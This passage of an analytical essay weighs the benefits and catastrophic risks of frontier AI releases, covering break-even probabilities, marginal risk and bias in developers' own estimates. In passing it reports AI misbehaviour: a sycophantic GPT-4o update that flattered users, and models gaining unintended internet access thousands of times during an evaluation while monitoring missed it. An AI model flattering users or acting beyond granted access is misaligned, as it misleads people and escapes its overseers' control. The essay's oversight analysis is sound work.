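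Even that improvement counts only for as long as the baseline would delay it. Suppose a new model would be worth $20 billion a year more to its users than the models they already have, which is about a fifth of Collis and Brynjolfsson's total. If the baseline is to release it three months later, releasing it now gains $5 billion, because users would have it after that anyway. A developer that compared the full $20 billion with the risk of releasing now would exaggerate the benefit fourfold. The benefit can be larger if waiting would also delay later models, or a drug that researchers would have discovered with this one, but the developer should then show how waiting would cause that delay.

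### Ordinary harms

Ordinary harms happen often enough to count. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received reports of $16.6 billion in losses for 2024. A model that raised such losses by 1% for a year would cost victims about $166 million, plus any losses they didn't report.

It is hard to find out whether the model raised them by 1%. A bank knows which customers lost money, but not which model wrote the emails that fooled them. The developer may see that an account asked for forty versions of a bank's security notice without knowing whether anyone fell for them. An investigator would need records from both the bank and the developer.

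Developers could learn more by staggering releases. If they gave a new model to randomly chosen groups of users a few weeks apart, they could compare how quickly each group finished its work and how many accounts in each tried to abuse the model. This would work less well for harm to people other than the user, since a fraudster in one group can steal from someone in another.

A cost-benefit estimate in dollars can include deaths only if they are given a dollar value. American agencies use the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from how much people will pay to slightly reduce their risk of dying, or how much extra they must be paid to accept a slightly higher one. The Department of Transportation's figure is over $13 million. Leaving deaths out to satisfy readers who object to pricing lives would give those deaths a value of zero in the total.

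Cyberattacks can fall between ordinary harm and catastrophe. Mowshowitz found it odd that Anthropic's August Risk Report left them out of its core threats, although he understood the argument that they are not catastrophic enough on their own. If that argument is right, someone still has to estimate the harm they cause and include it in H.

### The break-even probability

The probability of catastrophe is the least reliable number in the formula because there are no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate it. Break-even analysis reduces the need for an exact figure. The analyst calculates how much the release would have to raise that probability to cancel its other net gains, then considers whether the true increase is likely to be larger or smaller.

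If releasing a model three months earlier is worth $5 billion and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the earlier release breaks even if it raises the probability of catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points, or 1 in 2,000 ($5 billion divided by $10 trillion). Ordinary harms lower this threshold. If the earlier release also caused $1 billion of fraud, the threshold would be 0.04 percentage points.

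| Loss from the catastrophe | Net gain of $1 billion | Net gain of $5 billion | Net gain of $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% |
| $10 trillion | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| $100 trillion | 0.001% | 0.005% | 0.02% |

A loss of $10 trillion is plausible. In its February report, Anthropic quoted an estimate that Covid-19 would reduce economic output by $13.8 trillion, in addition to causing 7–13 million excess deaths.

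The method works well when all the credible estimates of p are on the same side of the break-even figure. If experts put the increase between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000, the release in the example passes without their having to settle their disagreement. The method is harder to apply to Anthropic's estimates for biological weapons.

In August, Anthropic split the risk from novel weapons into three steps. It gave ranges of 1–10% each for an attempt to build a weapon and for the attempt's success, and a 5–20% chance per decade that someone would use a finished weapon, deliberately or by accident. Mowshowitz reports overall estimates of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which match the product of the three ranges if there are about ten potential attackers.

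A risk of 1 in 50 per decade, spread evenly over time, is 0.05% every three months, which is the break-even figure in the example. But Anthropic expects such a weapon to do at least ten times as much damage as Covid, so a loss of $100 trillion would be more suitable. The range also doesn't show how much of the risk comes from AI. If the early release accounts for a tenth of the risk, the expected loss over three months is $5 billion at the top of the range and $12.5 million at the bottom. The benefit would then equal the expected harm at the top of the range and be 400 times as large at the bottom.

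Choosing a figure between the high and low estimates is hard. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 1 in 1,000. But if the two estimates are equally likely to be right, the expected probability is about 1 in 100, because averaging the high estimate with a lower one can reduce it by at most half. An analyst who dismisses the high estimate as an outlier would therefore make a serious error.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can also understate the risk, because the steps are not independent. Mowshowitz thought that large states would be much more likely to try if they believed they could succeed. If AI doubled the chance of success, and that doubled the number of attempts, the risk would quadruple.

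### From test scores to probabilities

A developer can measure how much its model helps with a dangerous task. In one test, Anthropic gave people two days to plan how to acquire a bioweapon. Those with only the internet scored an average of 25%, while those with a version of Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic's threshold for stronger protections was slightly higher, at 2.8 times. Every participant's plan contained critical failures.

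Nobody can derive a probability of catastrophe from those scores. Anthropic didn't know how skilled real attackers would be, and it had to test harmless substitutes for the dangerous tasks. Experts also disagree about how much tacit knowledge, the practical skill that written instructions don't convey, matters. If it matters a great deal, a good plan won't help a novice much.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. This shows that a determined person can acquire such skills, but estimating p would also require knowing how many others tried and failed.

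The expert panels can be very small. In an outside review of the public evidence on the later Claude Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR found that fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the human evaluations behind Anthropic's finding on novel weapons. Only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. METR criticised the February report's evidence on automated research but agreed that the risk was very low, only because of other evidence, including its own tests.

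GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* attempts a full estimate of the harm, using historical cases, expert opinion and the frequency of comparable events. It supposes that AI raises by ten percentage points the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1%. That would mean 12,000 more expected deaths a year, which GovAI values at about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million each.

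Without effective safeguards, a quarter of a year of harm at that rate costs $25 billion, five times the benefit of early release in the example. If safeguards prevented 80% of the harm, the remaining $5 billion would equal the benefit, so the decision would depend on whether they prevented more or less than 80%. Most of the data needed to find out is available only to the developer. For example, outsiders could not have known that Anthropic's filters were off for contractors until the company disclosed it.

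### Fat tails

The break-even table assumes that the size of the catastrophe is known. In 2009, Martin Weitzman, an economist who studied climate change, showed how badly cost-benefit analysis can go wrong when it isn't.

Suppose there is a 1% chance of a $10 billion disaster, which is an expected loss of $100 million. If each tenfold increase in size makes a disaster a hundredth as likely, a $100 billion disaster adds $10 million, a $1 trillion disaster adds $1 million, and the total settles at about $111 million. But if each tenfold increase makes a disaster a tenth as likely, every size adds another $100 million, and the total depends on the largest disaster the analyst is willing to consider. A distribution in which large losses remain this likely has a "fat tail".

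Weitzman argued that uncertainty about how widely outcomes vary raises the probability we should assign to extreme ones. In his model, consumption growth follows a normal distribution whose spread is unknown. Because the spread must be estimated from limited data, the forecast follows Student's t-distribution, which gives extreme outcomes much more weight. He also assumed that the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Together, these assumptions make the expected benefit of protecting some consumption against disaster infinite, a result he called the "dismal theorem".

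Weitzman didn't think society should spend an infinite amount on prevention, and he proposed limiting the loss by putting a finite value on the survival of civilisation. The result of the analysis then depends heavily on that value. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions, including the assumption that losses in wellbeing have no limit. The losses from delay may also have a fat tail, since a model held back for three months might have helped to stop a natural pandemic. Weitzman's argument therefore doesn't justify a general rule against releasing models, but it does mean that years of minor incidents may be weak evidence about the expected loss.

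### Growth and extinction

The economist Charles Jones has tried to weigh the extreme case, extinction, against economic growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), he considers an AI that makes people much richer but might kill everyone. How much risk they should accept depends on how quickly extra income loses its value to them.

A simplified version of his model shows why. The largest risk worth taking is 1 − u₀/u₁, where u₀ is people's wellbeing without AI, u₁ is their wellbeing with it, and extinction counts as zero. Suppose a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, so u₀ is 6, and that AI would multiply consumption by 100.

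With logarithmic utility, where each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, u₁ is 10.6 and people should accept up to a 43% chance of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, u₁ is 6.99 and the limit is 14%. Even infinite wealth would barely raise this limit, because u₁ could never exceed 7.

Jones's fuller model has the same pattern. With logarithmic utility, the gains can justify a one-in-three chance of extinction, while people are much more cautious if the marginal utility of consumption falls faster. But Jones found that even then, they may reasonably accept a large risk if AI also helps them live much longer, because added years of life don't lose their value as extra consumption does.

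In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones estimates what prevention is worth. If a statistical life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than America's annual output per head. In most of the cases he modelled, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk was worthwhile, even with no weight given to future generations.

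Both papers concern humanity's use of AI as a whole, while a single release brings only a little of the growth and risk. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports another estimate about AI as a whole, from a senior Anthropic safety researcher who put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's "low" ratings, which cover its existing models, but it doesn't show how much each new model contributes.

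### Marginal risk

If one chatbot refuses to help a criminal, the criminal can try another, so the danger might fall only slightly if one developer withdrew. Suppose five similar developers jointly create a 1% risk of catastrophe, and any one of them could reduce it to 0.9% by withdrawing. If each reports its marginal risk of 0.1 percentage points, the reports add up to 0.5 points and leave out half the total risk.

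If the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the expected loss is $100 billion, but the five developers' accounts include only $50 billion of it, or $10 billion for each developer's marginal risk. Suppose each developer also provides $15 billion of benefits that no rival could replace. Each then passes its own test by $5 billion, but together they fail by $25 billion, because their combined benefits are $75 billion and the expected loss is $100 billion.

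If a developer withheld a model, rivals would usually provide some of its benefits too. A developer that counts only its marginal risk should therefore count only its marginal benefits, as Anthropic did in February. Comparing all of a model's benefits with only its marginal risk would make almost any release look good.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the current version of Anthropic's policy, has made a strong case for marginal reasoning. A company controls only its own conduct. If it stops and the danger stays about the same, it has given up a great deal and protected hardly anyone. Stopping might even make matters worse, because some competitors would see an opportunity rather than a warning, and might find it easier to raise money and recruit. The company would also lose the influence on rivals and lawmakers that Anthropic listed among its benefits. Karnofsky thinks a company that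 is ahead can argue more credibly for everyone to slow down than one that has dropped out.

Karnofsky also thinks that absolute limits distort the estimates. If a finding of high risk would force a company to stop for years, its staff are under pressure to conclude that the risk is low. Without that consequence, they can describe the danger more honestly. He doesn't want to hide the total risk, and Anthropic still promises to acknowledge significant absolute risks. He also doesn't want the company to continue with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause is possible, and he accepts that pausing alone could someday be right.

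This is a good argument against one company stopping alone in the example. But all five could make the same argument, and the 1% risk would remain. Someone with authority over all of them could compare continuing with a joint stop, which no single company can bring about. Dividing the risk differently would not help much. The Shapley value, a standard rule for sharing joint costs, would assign each of five identical developers 0.2 percentage points. Their shares would add up to 1%, but no developer could remove its share of the risk by withdrawing.

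The marginal figure is also uncertain, because a release can change what competitors do. Anthropic acknowledged in February that others might train on its models' outputs or infer its methods, and that its commercial success might attract more investment to AI. If one developer's release made the other four hurry and added 0.2 points to the risk they create, its marginal risk would be 0.3 points instead of 0.1. Anthropic also said faster progress might reduce risk, for example by preserving democracies' lead over authoritarian states, so it is disputed whether this effect raises or lowers risk.

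Anthropic said that its February rating for both categories of chemical and biological weapon applied to marginal and absolute risk alike. It defined absolute risk as the risk if every developer had models and practices similar to its own. This is a useful test of whether Anthropic's conduct would be safe if every developer copied it, but it doesn't measure the risk from the actual industry, where some safeguards may be weaker.

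### Who could supply the numbers

| Entry | Who could estimate it | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Value of existing models to users | Outside economists | Choice experiments and trials |
| Gain from releasing a new model now | Economists working with the developer | Early access, test results and the alternative release date |
| Total losses from fraud and similar harms | Outsiders | Police, bank and insurance records |
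| One model's share of those losses | Investigators with access to the developer | Usage logs matched with victims' records |
| Effectiveness of safeguards | Assessors inside the company | Attack tests, monitoring data and records of failures |
| What competitors would do | A public authority | Confidential plans from several developers |
| Probability and size of a catastrophe | Experts from several fields | Judgement, informed by all of the above |

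Outsiders could estimate more of a frontier model's benefits and harms than they do now, particularly the benefits, where the methods are established and little of the evidence is dangerous to publish. Company data would narrow the uncertainty about safeguards and ordinary misuse, but it would not settle the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe, what value to place on the lives lost in one, or whether a dollar lost by a poorer person should count for more.

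A developer could still publish its estimate of the gain from releasing now instead of later, subtract ordinary harms, and state how much added catastrophic risk would cancel the remaining benefit. Readers who disagreed about the added risk could then compare their own estimates with that break-even figure.

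## How accurate estimates are when their authors gain from the result

A developer that published such a break-even figure would still have chosen most of the numbers behind it, and would earn more if the release went ahead. Developers have made few forecasts that can be checked against events, so it is hard to tell from AI alone how much their financial interest distorts their estimates. Railway promoters, drug companies, an aircraft maker and government regulators have left better evidence.

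### Forecasts for public works

*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the actual construction costs of 258 railways, bridges, tunnels and roads in 20 countries with the costs forecast at the time of the decision to build, adjusted for inflation. Costs exceeded the forecast in 86% of cases. The average overrun was 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads, and forecasts had not improved in 70 years.

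Railways also attracted far fewer passengers than their promoters expected. *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (2005) studied 210 projects and found that nine out of ten rail forecasts were too high, with the average forecast about double the real number. According to Flyvbjerg's *Survival of the Un-fittest* (2009), half of the road forecasts were wrong by more than 20%, but about as many were too low as too high. His best-known example is the Channel Tunnel. Its owner told investors that 10% would be a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs. Construction went 80% over budget, and revenues were half the forecast.

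Flyvbjerg and Bester's *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (2021) covers 2,062 public investments and finds that estimated benefit-cost ratios are typically 50–200% too high, depending on the type of project. In the first section's worked example, releasing the model now brought gains of $500 million against expected losses of $250 million, a ratio of 2. If that ratio were 100% too high, the true ratio would be 1 and the release would have no net benefit.

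*Forecast Errors and Welfare Conclusions Based on the Flyvbjerg Database* (Välilä, 2024) gives several reasons for caution. Other researchers can't freely examine the data. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues use first-year demand as a proxy for a project's lifetime benefits, and they count construction costs but not running costs or pollution. A project can also still be worthwhile if its forecast was inflated, since a forecast benefit-cost ratio of 4 that is 100% too high still leaves a ratio of 2. Errors also vary widely in size. *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (Eliasson, 2024) cites average overruns ranging from 8% for Norwegian roads to 135% for roads paid for by American development aid.

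### Lying, optimism and selection

Flyvbjerg and his colleagues concluded that lying was the best explanation, though they did not claim final proof. They argued that honest estimates would be too high about as often as too low, and that forecasters would have learned from their mistakes over 70 years. They also relied on interviews by the planning scholar Martin Wachs, in which American planners, engineers and economists admitted having to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. An economist at the US Army Corps of Engineers made a similar accusation in 2000.

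They rejected optimism as the main cause because they thought a whole profession would surely have noticed its own mistakes. But it might not have, because a railway can take ten years to build, and by then the forecaster may have changed jobs.

A third explanation is that governments tend to choose projects whose costs were underestimated, which can cause overruns even without lies or optimism. Suppose ten railway lines would each cost $100 million, and honest but imperfect forecasters put five of them at $80 million and five at $120 million. The forecasts are right on average. But if a government builds the five with the lowest forecasts, every one will cost 25% more than forecast, and the government will never learn that the other five forecasts were too high. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) proved in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* that unbiased forecasts will look biased in this way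 whenever they influence which projects go ahead. The effect lasts as long as forecasts contain random errors, so 70 years without improvement isn't proof of lying either.

Flyvbjerg and his colleagues suggested that road forecasts might be more accurate than rail forecasts because American states receive most highway money by formula, which gives promoters less reason to make a project look good. That is plausible, but selection could produce the same pattern, because the more candidates a government rejects, the further the chosen projects tend to fall short of their forecasts. The comparison between road and rail therefore can't show which of the two explains the difference.

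Selection alone probably doesn't explain the rail passenger forecasts. Suppose every candidate line would attract the same number of passengers, and governments built the 20% with the highest forecasts. The typical error (the standard deviation) would have to be roughly three-quarters of the true figure for those forecasts to be about double the truth. Eliasson and Fosgerau themselves say there is substantial evidence of deliberate deception.

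The three causes need different remedies. Liars respond to the risk of being caught, so Flyvbjerg and his colleagues recommend financial, professional or even criminal penalties for foreseeable errors. Outside checks also help. Eliasson cites Norwegian studies that found overruns fell sharply after the government began having outsiders check early estimates. An experiment in Gujarat, India, made pollution auditors more truthful by changing how they were chosen and paid.

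Penalties do less to correct optimism, because optimists believe their own estimates. The usual remedy is reference class forecasting, which starts from the results of similar past projects. If earlier railways cost 45% more than forecast, the analyst adds 45% to the forecast for the next one. Eliasson cites evidence that this method reduced overruns in Britain.

Adding the same percentage to every project's forecast does not correct for selection, because the same projects still look best. A better method is to move each forecast towards the average for all the candidates, and further when forecasts are less reliable. If the errors are as large as the real differences between projects, each forecast should move halfway to the average.

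It also helps to keep the decision open while the estimates improve. Costs in Swedish transport plans rose mostly during planning and by only about 7% after the final go-ahead, but the government rarely cancelled a project once it was in the plan. Eliasson, who reports this, also works for the Swedish Transport Administration, which draws up the plans. A developer that has announced a launch date may find it similarly hard to reconsider, although OpenAI did reconsider with GPT-6.1.

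### When the company supplies the evidence

Drug companies pay for many trials of their own products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to find that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of 100 sponsored ones would. Lundh and his colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions, and they had too little evidence to compare findings on side effects.

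Selection could explain some of this, because companies may pay mainly for trials of drugs they already expect to work. It doesn't so easily explain why conclusions agreed with results less often in sponsored studies than in other studies.

Sponsored studies did about as well as other studies on standard checks of method, and better at concealing who had received which treatment. Cochrane concluded that the standard checks miss the cause of the bias. The cause may be choices such as which rival treatment to test against or which result to emphasise. Similarly, an AI developer could carry out each test competently and still reach a conclusion that is too favourable.

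One remedy is to make researchers declare in advance what they will measure. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin looked at large American trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 reported a benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main measure beforehand. Other changes may have contributed to the drop. All these trials had public funding, which suggests that researchers' hopes can bias results even without a company's money. Anthropic gave up a similar safeguard when it stopped specifying its evaluations in advance.

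The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees of aircraft makers certify much of their own company's work on the agency's behalf. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing, according to the transportation department's inspector general.

The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing assumed that pilots would react to a false activation within about four seconds. A congressional investigation found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator in 2012 and had considered the result catastrophic. Boeing still gave the failure a less serious rating, which allowed a design where one faulty sensor could set off MCAS. This happened on two aircraft, which crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing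 346 people.

Boeing had a strong reason to downplay MCAS, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the MAX required pilots to train in a simulator. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software, though a jury later acquitted one of them of fraud. The four-second assumption may have been only optimistic, since it was consistent with official guidance.

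The MAX is a single case, and it is famous because it went so badly. The FAA had delegated certification work for decades while American flying became extremely safe. The regulator's own estimate also did not prevent the second crash. After the first crash, FAA analysts calculated that without a repair the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime, but the FAA let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the repair.

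### When someone can object

Estimators don't always favour their own interests. Regulators have an interest in understating the costs of their rules, but their forecasts are more often too high than too low in the sample studied by Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000). *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* compared the forecast costs of 28 rules with later studies of their actual costs. The forecast of total costs was too high for 14 rules and too low for only 3.

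Their 1999 working paper on the same subject gives several reasons. Regulators rarely allowed for new technology, and sometimes estimated the highest possible cost instead of the most likely one. They also relied on the affected industries for data. Early industry estimates of the cost of cutting sulphur dioxide emissions were as high as $1,500 a ton, but permits to emit a ton later sold for about $150. Other rules cost less than forecast because companies didn't fully obey them, as happened with a 1976 standard for coke ovens, so the benefits were smaller too.

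The paper contrasts regulation with public construction. An agency and its contractors both want the project to go ahead, so neither has much reason to draw attention to a low cost estimate. A company facing a new rule will complain if the regulator underestimates the cost, and has the records to support its complaint. When a developer assesses its own model, the people who might be harmed have a reason to object to a low estimate of risk, but they don't have the records to support their objection.

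The Environmental Protection Agency, whose estimates make up much of the sample, paid for part of this study, and Morgenstern was on leave from a senior post there. Few rules have had their actual costs studied afterward, so the 28 in the sample may not be typical.

Regulators do less well on benefits. Reviews by the research group Resources for the Future found that regulators had overestimated the benefits of 10 out of 22 rules or requirements by at least 25%, underestimated 6, and been fairly accurate about the other 6. This is according to a summary by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that usually favours less regulation. Ten against six is only weak evidence of bias, since random errors would produce a split at least that uneven about 45% of the time. But regulators were badly wrong about the benefits more often than they were right, and a public authority for AI might be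 too.

### Mistakes that AI companies have admitted

OpenAI misjudged the benefit of a GPT-4o update it released in April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company's explanation, reports that before the release the update did well in routine tests and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the favourable numbers.

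This looks like a mistake rather than deception. Users' approval is a poor measure of benefit because flattery increases approval without improving the answers. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it was judging the model by a measure close to the one it had trained it on. The problem gets worse when a developer tries several versions and releases the most popular, because it will tend to choose one whose popularity overstates its value.

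The mistake suited OpenAI's commercial interest, since users who like a model come back. One case can't show whether the company would have given the testers' doubts more weight if the numbers had been poor. OpenAI was candid about its reasoning, but only after users had complained about the flattery. It promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block future launches even when other measures looked good, and its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 is consistent with that promise.

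Anthropic's admissions in August 2026 are better evidence of candour, because outsiders could hardly have discovered the main problem it admitted. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people working through outside vendors had 133 million exchanges with Anthropic's models while the biological-weapons filters were off. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the logging, so the usual reviews could not have revealed the gap. Anthropic had not considered these platforms as a source of risk in its February report. The company now says the risk in February was low rather than very low.

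The February rating was therefore wrong in the company's favour. It was based on the assumption that a safeguard was working wherever it was supposed to. The World Bank coined the term "EGAP-principle", for "everything goes according to plan", to describe this kind of assumption in infrastructure forecasts.

Anthropic used one of its own models, Claude Sonnet 5, to search the old conversations, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. How reassuring this is depends on how many dangerous conversations the search missed. An assessor could estimate that number by hiding known examples among the transcripts and counting how many the model found. Anthropic concluded that it was now more likely to have similar problems it didn't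 know about.

Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, but said that its arguments probably still supported February's lower rating and that the change reflected greater uncertainty. Mowshowitz thought this caution was justified. Anthropic had argued that its monitoring would probably reveal serious misbehaviour, yet its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation, and the company noticed only when OpenAI's troubles prompted it to look back.

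Anthropic also published a critical review of its draft by another of its models, Mythos 5. The review describes one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports", the same fault that Cochrane found in sponsored trials. Anthropic called the criticism fair but said it had lacked time to address it in more detail.

The GPT-4o update and the missing filters both made a product look better or safer than it was. Bias would produce this pattern, but so would the way mistakes are discovered. An incident may expose a danger that a developer underestimated, but nobody finds out when a developer overestimates a danger and holds back a model that would have done no harm. Counting admitted mistakes would also make honest companies look worse than secretive ones. The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

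### A record that would show the bias

Nobody can check a rating such as "very low" against events. Developers could build a useful record by making numerical forecasts before each release and having somebody else report the results. A developer could forecast how many accounts it would ban for fraud in the first 90 days, what share of attacks would get past its safeguards, or how much time users would save in a randomised trial. OpenAI has made a start by using simulated use to forecast how often GPT-6 Astra would misbehave. It could publish the actual rate next to the forecast.

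If each forecast of harm is a median, meaning the true figure is equally likely to be above or below it, an unbiased developer would underestimate the harm about half the time. If harm exceeded the forecast in 15 of 20 cases, chance would be a poor explanation, because an unbiased developer would do that badly only about 2% of the time. If the bias were smaller, and harm exceeded the forecast 60% of the time, an analyst would need about 200 forecasts to have a good chance of detecting it, and more if a single overlooked flaw could skew all the forecasts for one model.

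To separate the causes, the record would need more than the developer's published figures:

- Forecasts for versions that the developer tested but didn't release would show how much of the error came from selection. Internal use could supply some of the results.
- Forecasts by an assessor with the same access and no stake in the release would show whether the quantities were simply hard to predict.
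- Private forecasts by the developer's own staff would help to distinguish optimism from misstatement. If those were accurate and the published ones were rosier, somebody had changed the numbers.

The definitions would also have to stay the same. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The company says its models may provide significant help but do not meet the new threshold. There may be good reasons for the change, but a forecast that no model would meet the threshold could come true because the threshold had changed.

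Even a long record would provide little direct evidence of how accurate estimates of catastrophic risk are. If a developer estimated the annual chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and the true chance was 1 in 100, there would still be about a 90% chance of ten years without one. The record could test estimates of how often some of the steps that lead to a catastrophe occur, such as safeguard failures.

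Readers can check how large an error would reverse a developer's conclusion. If a developer estimates that a release's benefits are more than three times its expected harms, the benefits would still exceed the harms even if that ratio were 200% too high, the top of Flyvbjerg and Bester's range. Public works are only a rough guide to AI, but a developer whose release would fail this test has more reason to let someone else check its figures.

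## How harms to a few people drop out of the total

Even with accurate forecasts, a total can hide who loses. In the first section's worked example, criminals used a model for frauds that cost victims $50 million. That could mean $100 from each of 500,000 people or $10,000 from each of 5,000. The net gain is the same either way, but in the second case the victims may have lost their savings. The second case is a concentrated harm, meaning a large loss to a small group, set against small gains to many. The example's table includes the fraud losses, but many concentrated harms are left out of such tables or counted at a fraction of their size.

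### Harms outside the scope

The risk-benefit determination in the February Risk Report leaves out every harm short of catastrophe. The harms that Anthropic handles elsewhere include self-harm, job losses, cyberattacks, political bias and encouraging users' delusions, according to an appendix.

Anthropic expects a narrow focus to produce sturdier safeguards, which often help against other risks too. It prioritises threats that are both highly damaging and highly likely, and those where AI clearly adds to existing dangers. It also favours prevention where early warnings would be hard to get. Suicide fits these criteria badly because it was common before chatbots existed, and the early warnings that a chatbot is making it more likely are people who have already been harmed.

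Concentrated harms aren't necessarily small in expectation either. If a chatbot contributed to 100 deaths a year that would not otherwise have happened, the loss would be over $1.3 billion at the US transportation department's value of a statistical life. That is more than the $1 billion expected loss from a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe.

Anthropic accounts for distressed users as one-sidedly as it does for displaced workers. Its February list of benefits includes work on users' well-being, but its list of costs omits any harm its models do to users.

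Other definitions of catastrophe exclude the same people. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's SB 53 has a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. But the harm must come from a single incident, so the deaths of sixty users in separate incidents over a year would not meet it.

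### A small share of a very large number

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had 800 million weekly users, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, which makes about 1.2 million people. An estimated 0.07%, or 560,000, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. The groups overlap, so the figures can't be added to get a total.

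OpenAI wrote detailed descriptions of each kind of conversation, had clinicians review them, and looked for matches in real traffic. It warned that rare events are hard to measure and that its estimates might change materially. A detector sensitive enough to find most real cases will also flag people in no danger. Suppose 800,000 users were planning suicide and the detector found 80% of them. If it also wrongly flagged 0.07% of everyone else, it would flag 1.2 million people in all, and nearly half would be false alarms. OpenAI doesn't say whether it corrected the published rate for such errors.

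The figures also can't show whether ChatGPT caused the distress, eased it or made no difference. In a 2023 federal survey, about 1.4% of American adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. The survey covers a different period and population, but given that rate, it is unsurprising that a product with 800 million users has many who are suicidal. To find out how the chatbot affected them, researchers would have to compare them with similar people who used a different version or none.

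A more useful figure would be how often ChatGPT responds badly to these users. For ordinary traffic, OpenAI reported only that an update had cut undesirable responses about suicide and self-harm by an estimated 65%. If the rate fell from 10% to 3.5%, and each of the 1.2 million people received one response, 42,000 people a week would still get a bad one. If it fell from 1% to 0.35%, 4,200 would. In a test using deliberately difficult conversations, the model met OpenAI's standards 91% of the time, which ABC7 News misreported as ChatGPT failing to direct people to help 9% of the time. The standards themselves are uncertain, since the clinicians who rated responses agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

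OpenAI seems not to have updated the 0.15% figure. Its *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gave a total of more than 900 million weekly users in February, which would mean more than 1.35 million people at the old rate. In May, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported a 50% improvement in safe responses about suicide and self-harm in long test conversations, but again gave no estimate of how many users were at risk. In August, NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) still cited the figure from the previous autumn.

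Teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and fewer than 2% chat with it for more than three hours straight, according to newer OpenAI figures reported in Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). The average is reassuring about most teenagers but doesn't show how the heaviest users are affected, and they could number up to 20,000 for every million teenage users. On the same day, 7 October, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported that OpenAI's alerts for parents never arrived when testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents. Because these alerts are meant for a few users, they can fail without changing the average.

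Small studies miss rare harms too. MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* recounts that research on heavy users led to a proposal to encourage people in very long sessions to take a break. Some OpenAI staff thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the idea lapsed until reports emerged months later of how severely some users had suffered. The objection may have been fair, but if 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, a random sample of 1,000 has about an even chance of including none of them.

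### People who never used the product

OpenAI can at least search its own records for distressed users, but a developer has a harder time noticing harm to someone who has never opened an account.

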